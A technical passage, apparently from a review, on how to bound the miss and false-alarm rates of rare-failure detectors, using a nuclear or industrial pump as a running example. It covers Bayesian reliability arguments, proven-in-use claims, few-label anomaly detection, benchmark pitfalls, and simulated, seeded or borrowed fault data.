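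4. Update this prior with n miles free of deaths:

confidence = 0.9(1 − ε)^n / [0.9(1 − ε)^n + 0.1(1 − p)^n].

The developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good and needs odds of 19 to 1, so a record without deaths must be about 2.1 times as likely for a good car as for a bad one. The ratio reaches that level at 69 million miles, when a good car has a 99% chance of a record without deaths and a bad car has a 47% chance.

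A developer who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million. The method can therefore require more or less driving than the standard calculation. No amount of driving supports a claim that the rate is below ε, because the developer stated no belief about lower rates.

The 69 million miles raise the developer's confidence only from 90% to 95%. Most of that 95% comes from the prior belief, so a regulator who doesn't accept the evidence for that belief has no reason to accept the result.

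A single death greatly increases the mileage required. Suppose the developer claims a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a little over a third of the human rate. By the formula above, supporting that claim takes about 186 million miles without a death. With one death, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion miles. Once a death has occurred, the worst-case prior places the good car at the lowest rate considered possible, one death per 10^15 miles. A death during testing would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence that the car is bad.

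### Extending operation in stages

Developers can also make a smaller claim that covers only the next period of operation rather than a product's whole life. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how far ahead a record without failures justifies confidence, which they call the confidence horizon.

Their simplest version starts from the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. If this is 90%, then after any period without a mishap, the chance of getting through five more periods of the same length without one is at least 94%. The worst case is a faulty system whose average time to a mishap is about 2.7 times the period already observed. Such a system had a 69% chance of getting through the first period without a mishap, but has only a 16% chance of getting through the next five.

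The table gives the prior probability of a fault-free system that a developer needs for each horizon.

| Horizon, as a multiple of past quiet operation | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

To be confident that a system will run without failure for a hundred times as long as its failure-free record, a developer needs to have been almost that confident beforehand that the system was fault-free. The record adds much more confidence over short horizons. A developer who initially gave the system only a 50% chance of being fault-free can still be 95% confident that it will run without failure for a further fifth of the period already observed.

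The horizon is measured in total operation, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If the horizon is five times past operation, a fixed fleet that has run for two months without failures can expect ten more failure-free months at the same confidence. If vehicles enter service at a steady rate, a year without failures justifies only about another year and a half. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years, then production adds ten a month, and the horizon immediately falls to 10 months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

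The method suits machines with limited tasks in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine, where a fault-free safety system is at least plausible. A single mishap removes all the confidence, because it disproves the assumption that the system has no faults. The starting probability can also be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software, despite expensive development and checking, had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

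The method is a poor fit for a pump detector. If engineers were 90% sure that the detector could never miss a failure, and it then caught five failures out of five, they could be 94% confident that it would catch the next 25. But few engineers could justify that initial 90% for a model trained on normal data, because normal data puts no upper limit on the miss rate.

### What breaks the bounds

All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same, that the trials are independent and that somebody notices every failure.

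Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix could do. Chambers, a systems engineer, argues that changing one line of code or one parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on hours of safe operation. He cites a 2019 outage at the internet company Cloudflare, in which a single faulty firewall rule disrupted much of the web.

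Zhao and colleagues offer a less drastic answer, in which the old record still counts for something. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the developer then updates it. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, they need no more miles to support the same claim. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. Developers who regularly retrain a detector face the same problem, and they can rarely be certain that a retrained model is no worse on faults they have no examples of.

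**Changed conditions.** The calculation by Zhao and colleagues also covers a car that moves to a new city. Ladkin shows that even a small change can matter. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail there, however long its clean record. Ladkin also describes software that soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer, although its developer had assured them that it did not depend on GPS.

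The pump data contain no restarts after a power cut, so even a million hours of such data without a failure would put no upper bound on the chance of failure during a restart of that kind. Three such restarts without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance is at most 63%.

**Dependent trials.** A pump that runs at steady flow for months may have no failures because nothing has stressed it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, model a safety monitor whose successes may come in runs. If the assessor has any doubt that the trials are independent, worst-case confidence rises at first as the failure-free record grows, then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures starts to look more like a spell of easy conditions than like reliability. Salako and Zhao (2022),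 in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found a similar decline when assessors start with too little confidence. In some of their scenarios, assessors had less confidence in a system with no failures than in one with a few.

**Unnoticed failures.** If operators notice only a share d of failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(n × d). For example, if they notice one failure in five, a million hours without a recorded failure give an upper bound of 15 failures per million hours instead of 3. Ladkin adds that one failure can mask another, so a log may be incomplete even when staff record everything they see.

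Leaving out the type of a failure can also make an analysis too optimistic, even if it looks cautious. Salako and Muhammad consider a log that contains one error by the safety monitor but doesn't specify whether it was a false alarm or a miss. An assessor who treats all errors alike can regain 95% confidence after enough further operation without errors. But if the log specifies the type, and the assessor has assumed only that the overall error rate isn't zero, no amount of further operation is enough in the worst case. A good monitor might practically never make that type of error, so a single one suggests that the monitor is bad.

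### Proven-in-use claims

A proven-in-use claim relies on operating history to show that a component is reliable enough for a new safety-critical job. Safety standards allow such claims. Real operation tests the complete system, including faults that nobody thought to list, and it can support modest reliability targets in a practical amount of time. Zhao and colleagues need fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 miles, given 90% prior confidence that the rate is at most one per 10,000 miles. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for statistical testing as well as evidence of good development, according to Bishop and colleagues.

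The objections are mostly about whether a particular history meets the conditions. Ladkin describes a customer who has run an operating system for 100 million hours without failure and wants to use it for a function that may fail at most once per 10 million hours. That is more than enough hours by the rule of three, but they aren't independent trials because an operating system carries information over from one moment to the next. The customer could treat each run from start-up to shutdown as one trial, but would then have to show that the same sequences of inputs will occur in the new job, which Ladkin considers close to infeasible. He finds the method much more suitable for functions that return to the same starting state after each use, as some reactor protection systems do.

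*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. For design faults, Western aviation regulators avoid this problem by checking that developers followed good practice instead of asking for a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini object that the required failure rate still applies, and this check doesn't show that the software meets it.

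These objections apply much less to using operating history to rule out high failure rates than to claims of very low ones. For a rare-failure detector, history can rule out a high false alarm rate much sooner than a high miss rate. UK nuclear guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini sets 1 in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure probability that can be claimed for safety-critical software. Demonstrating even that level takes about 30,000 demands without a software failure. Each pump failure is one demand on the detector, so at five pump failures a year it would need 6,000 years to face that many.

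## Experiments with few or no abnormal examples

The pump's developer has no theoretical guarantee about missed faults, but a detector might still catch most of them in practice. Researchers check this by training detectors on few or no failures, then testing them on failures held out of training. These experiments also show roughly how many recorded failures a developer needs before training on them is worthwhile.

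Many of these studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal example gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect ones give 100%.

### How many faults change the ranking

*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* compared 14 detectors on artificial data, which let the researchers generate as many faults as they wanted and calculate the best achievable result. Healthy readings formed three clusters in a row. About 200 small clusters of faulty readings, meant to imitate a wide variety of faults, formed a shell around the middle healthy cluster.

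Six of the detectors were trained on healthy data only, four were ordinary classifiers trained on labelled healthy and faulty readings, and four combined the two approaches. The training sets held 1,000 to 10,000 readings, of which 0.05% to 20% were faulty. The test set held about 41,000 readings, half of them faulty. The table shows which approach had the highest average AUROC.

| Faulty examples in training | Readings with 2 features | Readings with 10 features |
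|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | Healthy data only | Healthy data only |
| 25 to 30 | Healthy data only, with one exception | Healthy data only |
| 40 | Classifiers, or healthy data only in the largest training set | Combined |
| 50 to 80 | Classifiers | Combined |

The ranking changed because the detectors that used labels improved, while the others barely changed. With ten features and 5 faults among 1,000 readings, a detector that measures the distance to nearby healthy readings had an AUROC between 95.4% and 97.5% in most runs, and the best combined detector ranged from 87.0% to 96.3%. With 50 faults among 10,000 readings, the distance-based detector ranged from 96.9% to 97.4%, and the combined one from 96.7% to 98.1%.

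Adding healthy readings while keeping the number of faults fixed rarely made a statistically significant difference. This fits the theorem by Wang and colleagues, in which a model's error depends on the number of abnormal examples.

The simulated faults were independent of each other, so the pump's developer should compare these thresholds with the number of failures, not the number of windows. The hundred abnormal windows are equivalent to about 5.5 independent ones, well within the range where healthy data alone worked best. At five failures a year, the operator would need four years to record 20 failures and ten years to record 50.

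The results for very few faults are also somewhat optimistic. The researchers used labelled faults to tune even the detectors that learned only from healthy data, which a developer with no examples of faults can't do. For each approach, they also counted only the detector that did best on the test data in each run, although a developer has to choose one beforehand.

Choosing a detector by cross-validation is risky when faults are scarce. The study split each training set into five parts and tested on each in turn, so with five faults, each part contained only one. With two features and 1,000 readings, the detector that scored best in cross-validation could lose up to 48 percentage points of AUROC on the real test. With 10,000 readings and 50 faults, the loss was at most about 4 points.

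### Recorded failures in time series

Real failures last for many readings and may resemble one another, so a detector might need fewer examples of them. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* with STAND, a small supervised neural network that reads a stretch of sensor data forwards and backwards, then estimates the probability that each time step is abnormal. They compared STAND with 19 other methods on five data sets. They trained the supervised models on the first half of each record and tested every method on the second half.

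They conclude that five to seven recorded failures are enough for STAND to overtake complex detectors that use no failure labels. But they base this on CCE, a score that members of the same team developed and that rewards confident, consistent predictions. On data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, STAND scored 16.7 after seven failures and 30.6 after fifteen. Five neural networks trained only on normal data scored 37 to 38 in the study's main comparison, which divided the data differently.

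The threshold is higher on other measures. The next table uses PSM, a set of computer-server records, to compare STAND with two detectors that use no failure labels. These are principal component analysis (PCA), a simple linear method, and CATCH, a large neural network. The average score combines six measures, including CCE and AUROC. The last row comes from the main comparison.

| Failures in STAND's training data | AUROC: STAND | AUROC: PCA | Average score: STAND | Average score: PCA | Average score: CATCH |
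|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 68% | 73% | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.2 |
| 23 | 80% | 74% | 46.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| 35 | 81% | 79% | 47.9 | 46.3 | 43.4 |
| 43 | 67% | 78% | 47.0 | 45.7 | 44.7 |

On the average score, STAND was behind CATCH with 12 failures, level with it at 23 and ahead at 35. This crossover is close to the simulation's threshold of roughly 25 to 50 faults, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to from their headline figures. STAND's AUROC was less stable and was lower with 43 failures than with 23, possibly because the test period, and therefore the failures STAND had to find, also changed from row to row.

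STAND's average score across all five data sets was 54.7, compared with 47.1 for the best detector that used no failure labels. Two of the six measures came from members of the team, and excluding those measures reduces the lead from 7.6 points to about 2. The other supervised models were no better on average than PCA.

A more controlled test in the same study supports the value of labels. Zhong and colleagues trained the same network twice, once to reconstruct sensor readings without failure labels and once to classify them with labels. The average AUROC rose from 61% without labels to 81% with them. However, PCA reached 82% without labels, so part of that gain came from reconstruction with this network being a weak way to use unlabelled data.

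### Using one or two failures to set the threshold

Nie and colleagues tested their method on simulated turbofan engines, using a few abnormal windows only to set the alarm threshold. When they had no failure examples, they set the threshold so that 5% of healthy validation windows exceeded it. When they had a few, they chose the threshold that best separated the abnormal windows from the healthy ones.

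Using one or two abnormal windows made the detector miss far more faults in the most complex set of engines, which had six operating conditions and two fault types.

| Abnormal windows used | Miss rate | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 56% | 100% |
| 2 | 58% | 100% |
| 4 | 31% | 100% |
| 8 | 33% | 100% |
| All available | 2% | 96% |

A single abnormal window can come from an engine close to failure and score far above any healthy window. Any threshold between their scores then separates the examples perfectly, but a high threshold misses milder faults. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny set of examples can be biased towards one engine or stage of wear. A developer could guard against this by choosing the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms acceptable, which requires only healthy data.

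The AUROC also changed with the number of abnormal windows, from 98.4% with none to 97.5% with one and 99.8% with eight, even though it doesn't depend on the threshold. These values match, to every reported decimal, the paper's results elsewhere for different ways of combining the three parts of its anomaly score. The failures may therefore have influenced the choice of score as well as the threshold. If so, the experiment doesn't isolate the value of setting the threshold.

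Thresholds were also a problem in *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, a study of clogged pump screens in the cooling-water system of the Hope Creek nuclear plant in the United States. Its abstract lists four methods, but the full paper gives results for three: PCA, an autoencoder, and a network that measures how far a sample lies from the centre of the healthy data. Each sample covered ten days of hourly readings from 69 signals. There were 7 faulty and 23 healthy samples from 2014, and 4 faulty and 18 healthy ones from 2018.

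All three methods did well when the researchers trained and tested them on data from the same year. When they moved from the plant's 2014 readings to its 2018 readings, which had a different distribution, PCA did worst and the autoencoder struggled to detect the faults. The distance-based network separated the 2018 samples perfectly, but only after the researchers adjusted its threshold. An operator in 2018 would have had to make that adjustment without knowing which samples were faulty.

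Even a perfect result on four faulty samples is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence. The samples also ran from five days before each cleaning to five days after it. A detector could have recognised the cleaning or the recovery, so the study doesn't show that it would have warned in time.

All of these experiments indicate that a handful of failures is seldom enough to train a reliable classifier. A detector trained only on normal data is the better starting point for the pump, with the five failures kept mainly for testing.

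### When the recorded failures are unrepresentative

Training on a few failures can work worse than training on none if those failures all shift a reading in the same direction. Suppose every failure in the pump archive is a leak, which lowers the outlet pressure. A simple classifier may learn to treat lower pressure as more abnormal. A blocked outlet pipe raises the pressure, so the classifier would rank a blocked pump as safer than a healthy one. A detector trained only on normal examples could catch both faults by measuring how far the pressure is from its usual value in either direction.

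Something similar may have happened in the simulation study. With two features and only 5 faults among 1,000 readings, the AUROC of one classifier, a support vector machine, ranged from 16% to 95%. In its worst runs, it ranked most faults as more normal than healthy readings. The faults were sampled at random, but five points can't cover the whole shell, and some samples will be badly lopsided. With 50 faults, the same method reached an AUROC of at least 97.6% in nearly all runs.

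Zhong and colleagues note that real archives also tend to omit slow or subtle failures. In their SWaT test, STAND gave a score near zero when a tank-level sensor's reading dropped sharply, because nothing similar had occurred in its training data. The detectors they plotted that were trained only on normal data also missed this event, so training without labels does not guarantee that a detector will catch a new kind of fault.

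These individual examples don't show how often training on a biased set of failures makes a detector worse. Developers can check for this effect in their own data by training on all but one fault type, testing on the missing type, and comparing the result with that of a detector trained only on normal data. For the pump, the seal and inlet tests would each include only one failure.

Some designs reduce this problem. In the simulation with ten features, the best combined detector fed the scores of several normal-only detectors into a classifier, so it still had information about unfamiliar readings. A developer could also run the two kinds of detector side by side and let either raise an alarm, though this would cause more false alarms.

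### Failures hidden in the normal data

Data assumed to be normal may contain unlabelled failures. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how such failures affect 11 detectors trained on normal SWaT data. They added readings from attacks on the water plant to the training data as if they were normal, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the original data. The validation and test data stayed clean.

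They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of abnormal cases the detector catches. The table shows F1 before and after they added the smallest amount of randomly chosen attack data.

| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | F1, clean data | F1, 1% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of a sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 |
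| Local outlier factor | Density compared with nearby points | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby points | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| k-nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest point | 0.85 | 0.34 |

Detectors that summarise the data more broadly were much more stable. PCA lost at most 0.045 in any test, a one-class support vector machine 0.068, and a histogram method 0.007. An isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a reading from the rest, lost almost nothing. But these four were weaker on clean data, where the isolation forest missed 42% of attack readings and PCA 31%, compared with 14% for the local outlier factor.

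The losses are large because an attack reading in the training data gives similar test readings a close neighbour, so they no longer look unusual. The experiment probably exaggerates this effect. For most detectors, the researchers split individual readings between training and test at random, so an attack reading in the training data could come from moments before or after a test reading in the same attack. An unlabelled pump failure in the training data would hide the next one this effectively only if the two looked very similar.

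Ozbek and colleagues also added random noise to some of the normal readings, with little effect on the results. They tested only one level of random noise, so a steady drift in a sensor could still matter. It is uncertain how the results apply to the pump, because late labels could leave 900 abnormal windows in its normal data, a proportion less than a tenth of the smallest tested. The developer could train one detector with the 200 hours before each failure and another without them, then compare how well each detects a failure left out of both training sets.

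### Why benchmark scores mislead

Wu and Keogh argued in 2021 that many popular test sets created an illusion of progress because they contained anomalies that were trivial to detect, wrong labels and unrealistically dense anomalies. Apartsin and Aperstein describe this criticism and a more recent analysis of industrial benchmarks, which found that most anomalies show up on a single sensor. A fixed limit on that sensor may therefore detect them as well as a neural network does.

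Apartsin and Aperstein separated the faults that a simple range check could find from those it could not. On one industrial data set, their detector had an AUROC of 95% for all the faults, but 85% for those the range check could not find.

Leaving out ambiguous cases can also make a test easier. Nie and colleagues counted engine windows as healthy if at least 125 operating cycles remained before failure, and as abnormal if no more than 30 remained. They excluded the windows in between from the detection test, although an early warning would be most useful there.

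Point adjustment, a common scoring rule, can reward random alarms because it counts a single alarm anywhere in a failure as detecting every time step of that failure. Apartsin and Aperstein cite an experiment in which random scores beat every leading model on two water-system data sets under this rule.

Point adjustment inflates the F1 of random alarms mainly when failures are unrealistically common. Suppose 12% of time steps are abnormal, each failure lasts 100 steps, and a detector raises alarms at random on 5% of steps. Its F1 before adjustment is 0.07. But it has a 99.4% chance of raising at least one alarm during each failure, so point adjustment raises its F1 to about 0.84. At the pump's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the adjusted F1 would be only 0.004, because false alarms would far outnumber correct detections.

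The choice of threshold can also inflate F1. Zhong et al. and Apartsin and Aperstein both report F1 at whichever threshold works best on the test data. They disclose this and do the same for every detector, but an operator has to set the threshold before the next failure occurs.

If a developer divides windows at random between the training and test sets, windows from the same failure usually end up in both. For example, the pump's blocked inlet has only five windows. If 70% of all windows go into training and one of these five lands in the test set, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the other four is in training. The test then measures how well the detector recognises a blockage it was trained on, rather than a new one.

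The remedy is to keep all windows from a failure and the period leading up to it on the same side of the split. Splitting by time mostly achieves this, though one failure in the server data straddled the boundary in the 23-failure test. Nie and colleagues split by engine, which also prevents a detector from benefiting from the peculiarities of a machine it has already seen.

Zhong and colleagues took their five data sets from TSB-AD, a current benchmark suite for time series, and used several measures that don't depend on point adjustment. The data still differ greatly from data from rare-failure monitoring. In the test half of one set, 49% of time steps were abnormal. In another, only 0.2% were, but they all belonged to a single failure, so the result shows almost nothing about how consistently a detector catches failures.

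### Why test failures are so plentiful

Researchers need many test failures to measure a miss rate precisely. The simulation study had about 20,000 faulty test readings, enough to measure a 15% miss rate to within half a percentage point. The pump operator would need 4,000 years to collect that many at five failures a year.

With five failures, the operator can barely tell a good detector from a poor one. If one detector misses 15% of failures and another misses 30%, and their misses are independent, the better one catches more of the five only 58% of the time. Otherwise they tie or the worse one catches more. A large experiment can therefore help a developer choose which methods to try, provided the pump's faults resemble those in the experiment.

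Scores from such experiments don't carry over directly to operation. The local outlier factor scored an F1 of 0.88 on clean SWaT data in a test where about 12% of readings were abnormal. That score implies a false alarm rate of roughly 1.5%. With the same error rates at the pump's base rate, about 0.6% of alarms would be real and F1 would fall to about 0.01.

The AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, but it averages over all false alarm rates, including many that no operator would accept. In the simulation study, the best possible detector had an AUROC of 99% on both problems, but at a 1% false alarm rate it missed 7.4% of faults on one and 15% on the other. For half the pump's alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be near 0.01%, so the developer needs to know the miss rate at that setting. The operator has the tens of thousands of healthy windows needed to measure it, but too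 few independent failures.

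## Simulated, seeded and borrowed failures

At five failures a year, the pump's developer cannot wait for enough real ones and may look for substitutes. Engineers can simulate a failure on a computer, create a seeded fault by deliberately putting a real defect into real equipment, or borrow records from a similar machine that has already failed. A result carries over to the operator's pumps only if the substitute changes the sensor readings much as a real failure would.

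### A simulated reactor pump

A simulator calculates what each sensor would read if a part such as a seal failed. It has to get the fault's effect on every monitored reading roughly right, including how quickly the fault develops. It also has to reproduce the noise and ordinary variation of a real plant, because these determine how small a change a detector can pick out.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, tried this approach on the two recirculation pumps that drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, ran a training simulator at full power for about four hours and recorded 46 parameters once a second. They selected seven as inputs: reactor power, and the flow rate, upper seal pressure and lower seal pressure of each pump. They based the choice on expert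 judgement and on plots of trial runs in which they had triggered pump malfunctions.

The team trained an autoencoder to reconstruct short windows of these seven readings, and a separate classifier to identify six malfunctions: a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure in each pump. They simulated 500 one-minute runs of each malfunction, with severities from 0.1% to 50%, to train and test the classifier. The classifier has no category for normal operation, so it always outputs a malfunction and is useful only after the autoencoder has raised an alarm.

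The team first set the alarm threshold at the largest reconstruction error in the training data. This flagged some normal operation as abnormal, so they doubled the threshold. They then tested both models on 27 one-hour runs in which malfunctions started 10 to 30 minutes in. The autoencoder detected all 27 malfunctions, and the classifier identified each one correctly. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 42.5 seconds.

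Villarreal and colleagues calculated the delay as the absolute difference between the start of the malfunction and the alarm, so a false alarm seven seconds before the malfunction would count as a seven-second delay. They give no false alarm rate for the doubled threshold. The 27 runs contain 8.5 hours of normal operation before the malfunctions began. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in that time, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 8 a day at 95% confidence.

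The classifier's 99.92% accuracy on the one-minute runs is also less impressive than it looks, because the team assigned runs to training and testing at random. For a test run at 10.2% severity, there was about a 96% chance that the training set included a run of the same malfunction at 10.1% or 10.3%. The simulator's output is deterministic, so that run is likely to be nearly identical to the test run.

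### The leak that the inputs did not capture

Villarreal and colleagues then simulated a seventh malfunction, a leak in a heat exchanger tube, and trained a new classifier on all seven using the same seven inputs. It performed worse than the original, and adding the leak affected how it learned the other six malfunctions. The autoencoder could not distinguish the leak from normal operation. They do not quantify either result.

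The team attributes both results to the inputs, which did not capture the plant's response to the leak. The new classifier was trained on labelled examples of the leak and still performed poorly, so a shortage of abnormal examples was not the problem. More normal data would not have helped either. The team does not report trying the other 39 recorded parameters, one of which might have revealed the leak.

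The original test's 27 detections out of 27 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 10.5% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/27)). That bound applies only to faults drawn from the same mix as those tested, and the leak did not come from that mix. Each malfunction had only four or five runs, so the upper bound for any one malfunction is 53% with four runs or 45% with five.

Every run in the study started at full power, so the study would fill only one row of a table like the one for the pump. Reactors also run at reduced power, for example as their output declines before refuelling. The tests covered only faults that reached full severity instantly, and Villarreal and colleagues say it is uncertain how the classifier would respond to slower ones. Their longest autoencoder window was 20 seconds. If a seal deteriorates over several months, its readings barely change within a window, so the detector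 has to recognise that their level is wrong.

Another NRC study, *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring* (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used more varied simulations. The researchers simulated a leak into a heat exchanger that protects the bearings of a reactor coolant pump. The leak grew in steps from zero to 50 gallons a minute over more than two hours. They repeated the simulation at three power levels and three stages in the life of the reactor core, giving nine operating conditions.

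They started with 92 variables and kept the 53 that varied during the simulations. The strongest indicator of a leak changed as the core aged. For leaks of up to 5 gallons a minute, it was the level in one cooling-water tank early in the core's life and the flow of returning cooling water near the end. A developer who simulated the leak only with a fresh core might therefore rely on the wrong sensor later. The nine conditions cover the operating states much better than the recirculation-pump study did, but they cover only one fault.

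### Seeded faults in real equipment

Seeded faults don't depend on a simulator's accuracy, because real sensors record a real disturbance. *Anomaly Detection in Liquid Sodium Cold Trap Operation with Multisensory Data Fusion* describes an example from Argonne National Laboratory. A cold trap purifies liquid sodium by cooling it until the impurities crystallise. If the trap malfunctions, the sodium lines can plug.

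The Argonne researchers recorded 31 variables for about seven hours on one day. Late in the run they disconnected a damper and choked the blower that cools the trap, creating a disturbance that lasted about 20 minutes. Air flow fell to less than a sixth of its normal value, then overshot as the control system compensated. The largest temperature spike was only 3.7 °C, but the disturbance was visible in 26 of the 31 variables.

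An autoencoder trained on normal operation detected a recorded disturbance. The researchers then weakened the disturbance step by step while leaving the sensor noise unchanged. The autoencoder could still detect the disturbance when its signal, averaged across the sensors, was smaller than the noise.

The weakened copies indicate how faint this disturbance can be before the detector misses it. They aren't additional faults, though, and detecting one fault out of one is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%. A single day's data is also weak evidence about false alarms on other days. Argonne National Laboratory's *Advances in machine learning for nuclear power operations spell a brighter future* acknowledges that not every spike is an anomaly. The team planned to count a spike as an anomaly only if the signal stayed above the threshold for some time.

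A seeded fault can stand in for a natural one only if it affects the readings in the same way. A machined notch is usually clean and confined to one spot, whereas natural damage can be spread out and of several kinds at once. Researchers can check whether the effects on the readings match by using bearings from Paderborn University. According to *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026), the collection has 6 healthy bearings, 12 with artificial damage and 14 with real damage from accelerated lifetime tests. *A Robust Deep Learning System for Motor Bearing Fault Detection* (2023) describes two ways of using them. One is to train a model on artificial damage and test it on real damage. The other, which the paper describes as less challenging, is to use real damage for both.

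Seeding a fault must also leave no other trace in the data. Technicians have to open a pump to damage its bearing, so every faulty window would come from a recently reassembled pump. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, warn that a model may learn to recognise interference that is present in all the fault recordings but absent from the healthy ones. The developer can guard against this by opening and reassembling some healthy pumps.

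A model can also learn to recognise individual machines. Vieira and colleagues illustrated this with 48 artificial bearings, half of them faulty. Each had three features related to the fault and one that identified the bearing. The fault features alone allowed at most 90.3% accuracy, but models tested on bearings they had trained on exceeded this because they had partly memorised which bearings were faulty.

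They then examined 18 papers on bearing faults from 2025. Eight split the data at random and nine by operating condition, and neither method keeps each bearing's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. The last did not describe its split. All 18 reported results of at least 94%. In earlier studies that Vieira and colleagues cite, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when researchers used different bearings for training and testing. Some of that fall could have come from training on fewer bearings, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test bearings. The model still scored higher on bearings it had been trained on.

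They also found that performance on new bearings depended decisively on the number of different bearings in the training data. A developer with a limited budget would therefore probably learn more by damaging one bearing in each of ten pumps than by recording one damaged pump for ten times as long.

### Failures borrowed from another machine

An operator may have a complete failure record for one pump and only healthy data for another. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (Wang, Li and Shi, 2026) proposes a method for this situation and tests it on two bearings of different types, run on the same rig at the same speed but under different loads. The source bearing supplied healthy and faulty data, and the target bearing supplied only healthy data for training.

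A control chart first marks where the source bearing's vibration departs from its healthy level, and a person checks the result. A neural network then learns to separate the source's healthy windows from its faulty ones. At the same time, it learns to represent the readings so that the two bearings are hard to tell apart and a boundary learned on the source can apply to the target. The main innovation is to penalize the network whenever it assigns a probability of failure to the target's healthy windows.

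Making the bearings indistinguishable can go too far. Only the source data include faults, so a perfect match would place the source's faulty windows among the target's healthy ones. The classification goals counteract this. In the ideal outcome that Wang and colleagues analyse, the healthy windows from both bearings overlap and the source's faults stay separate. Their proof assumes that the network correctly classifies all the source windows and the target's healthy windows.

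The table shows average results on the target over five training runs. About two-thirds of the test windows were faulty, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have done quite well.

| Method | Miss rate | Share of alarms that were real | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every window | 0% | 67% | 0.80 |
| Train on the source bearing only | 50% | 100% | 0.66 |
| Also match the two bearings' readings | 26% | 92% | 0.82 |
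| Also penalise alarms on healthy target data | 29% | 99.97% | 0.83 |

The penalty barely changed F1, but it would matter far more if failures were rare. At the pump's base rate of 1 in 10,000, about one alarm in seven would be real with the error rates in the last row, compared with about one in 1,800 without the penalty. These figures are rough because the test contained only about ten seconds of healthy running.

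Wang and colleagues state that the method offers no comparable control over misses. Whether it detects the target's faults depends on how closely they resemble the source's. In this experiment the source bearing's cage, which holds the balls in place, had broken, and a different kind of failure in the target might not resemble that fault at all. The 29% miss rate is the share of windows missed from a single failure, so it doesn't indicate what share of other bearing failures the method would catch.

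The healthy target data also have to be clean. The researchers swapped the roles of the two bearings and added artificial noise to the new target. With the strongest random noise and a moderately growing fault signal, their method scored an F1 of 0.71, below the 0.79 of a simpler method that only matched the bearings. Their method did better with added vibration at fixed frequencies, such as a nearby motor might cause. Under that vibration, the other methods raised alarms on almost every window, while 37% to 48% of the new method's alarms were real.

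For the pump fleet, borrowing failure data could help detect worn bearings, because three pumps have already had them. No pump in the fleet has had a cracked shaft, so the operator would first need to find a similar machine that has.

### Generated anomalies and their quality

Developers can also create abnormal examples without modelling a particular fault, by altering healthy data or training a generative model. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* is a recent attempt to do this with vibration signals. Such examples are easy to produce, but bad ones can make a detector worse. If a generated failure is indistinguishable from healthy operation, the detector learns to raise alarms on healthy pumps. If it is very unrealistic, the detector learns little about where to draw the boundary between healthy and abnormal operation.

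Perini, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Auxiliary Anomalies with the Expected Anomaly Posterior*, devised a score that penalises both defects. In simplified notation,

score = (a + wq) / (1 + w),

where q is the estimated probability that the example is abnormal, w is larger when the training data contain similar examples, and a is the share of abnormal examples in the training data. Suppose a is 0.01. A convincing failure with q = 0.9 and w = 1 scores about 0.46. An unrealistic one, with nothing similar in the training data, has w = 0 and scores 0.01. One that looks completely healthy, with q = 0 and w = 1, scores 0.005.

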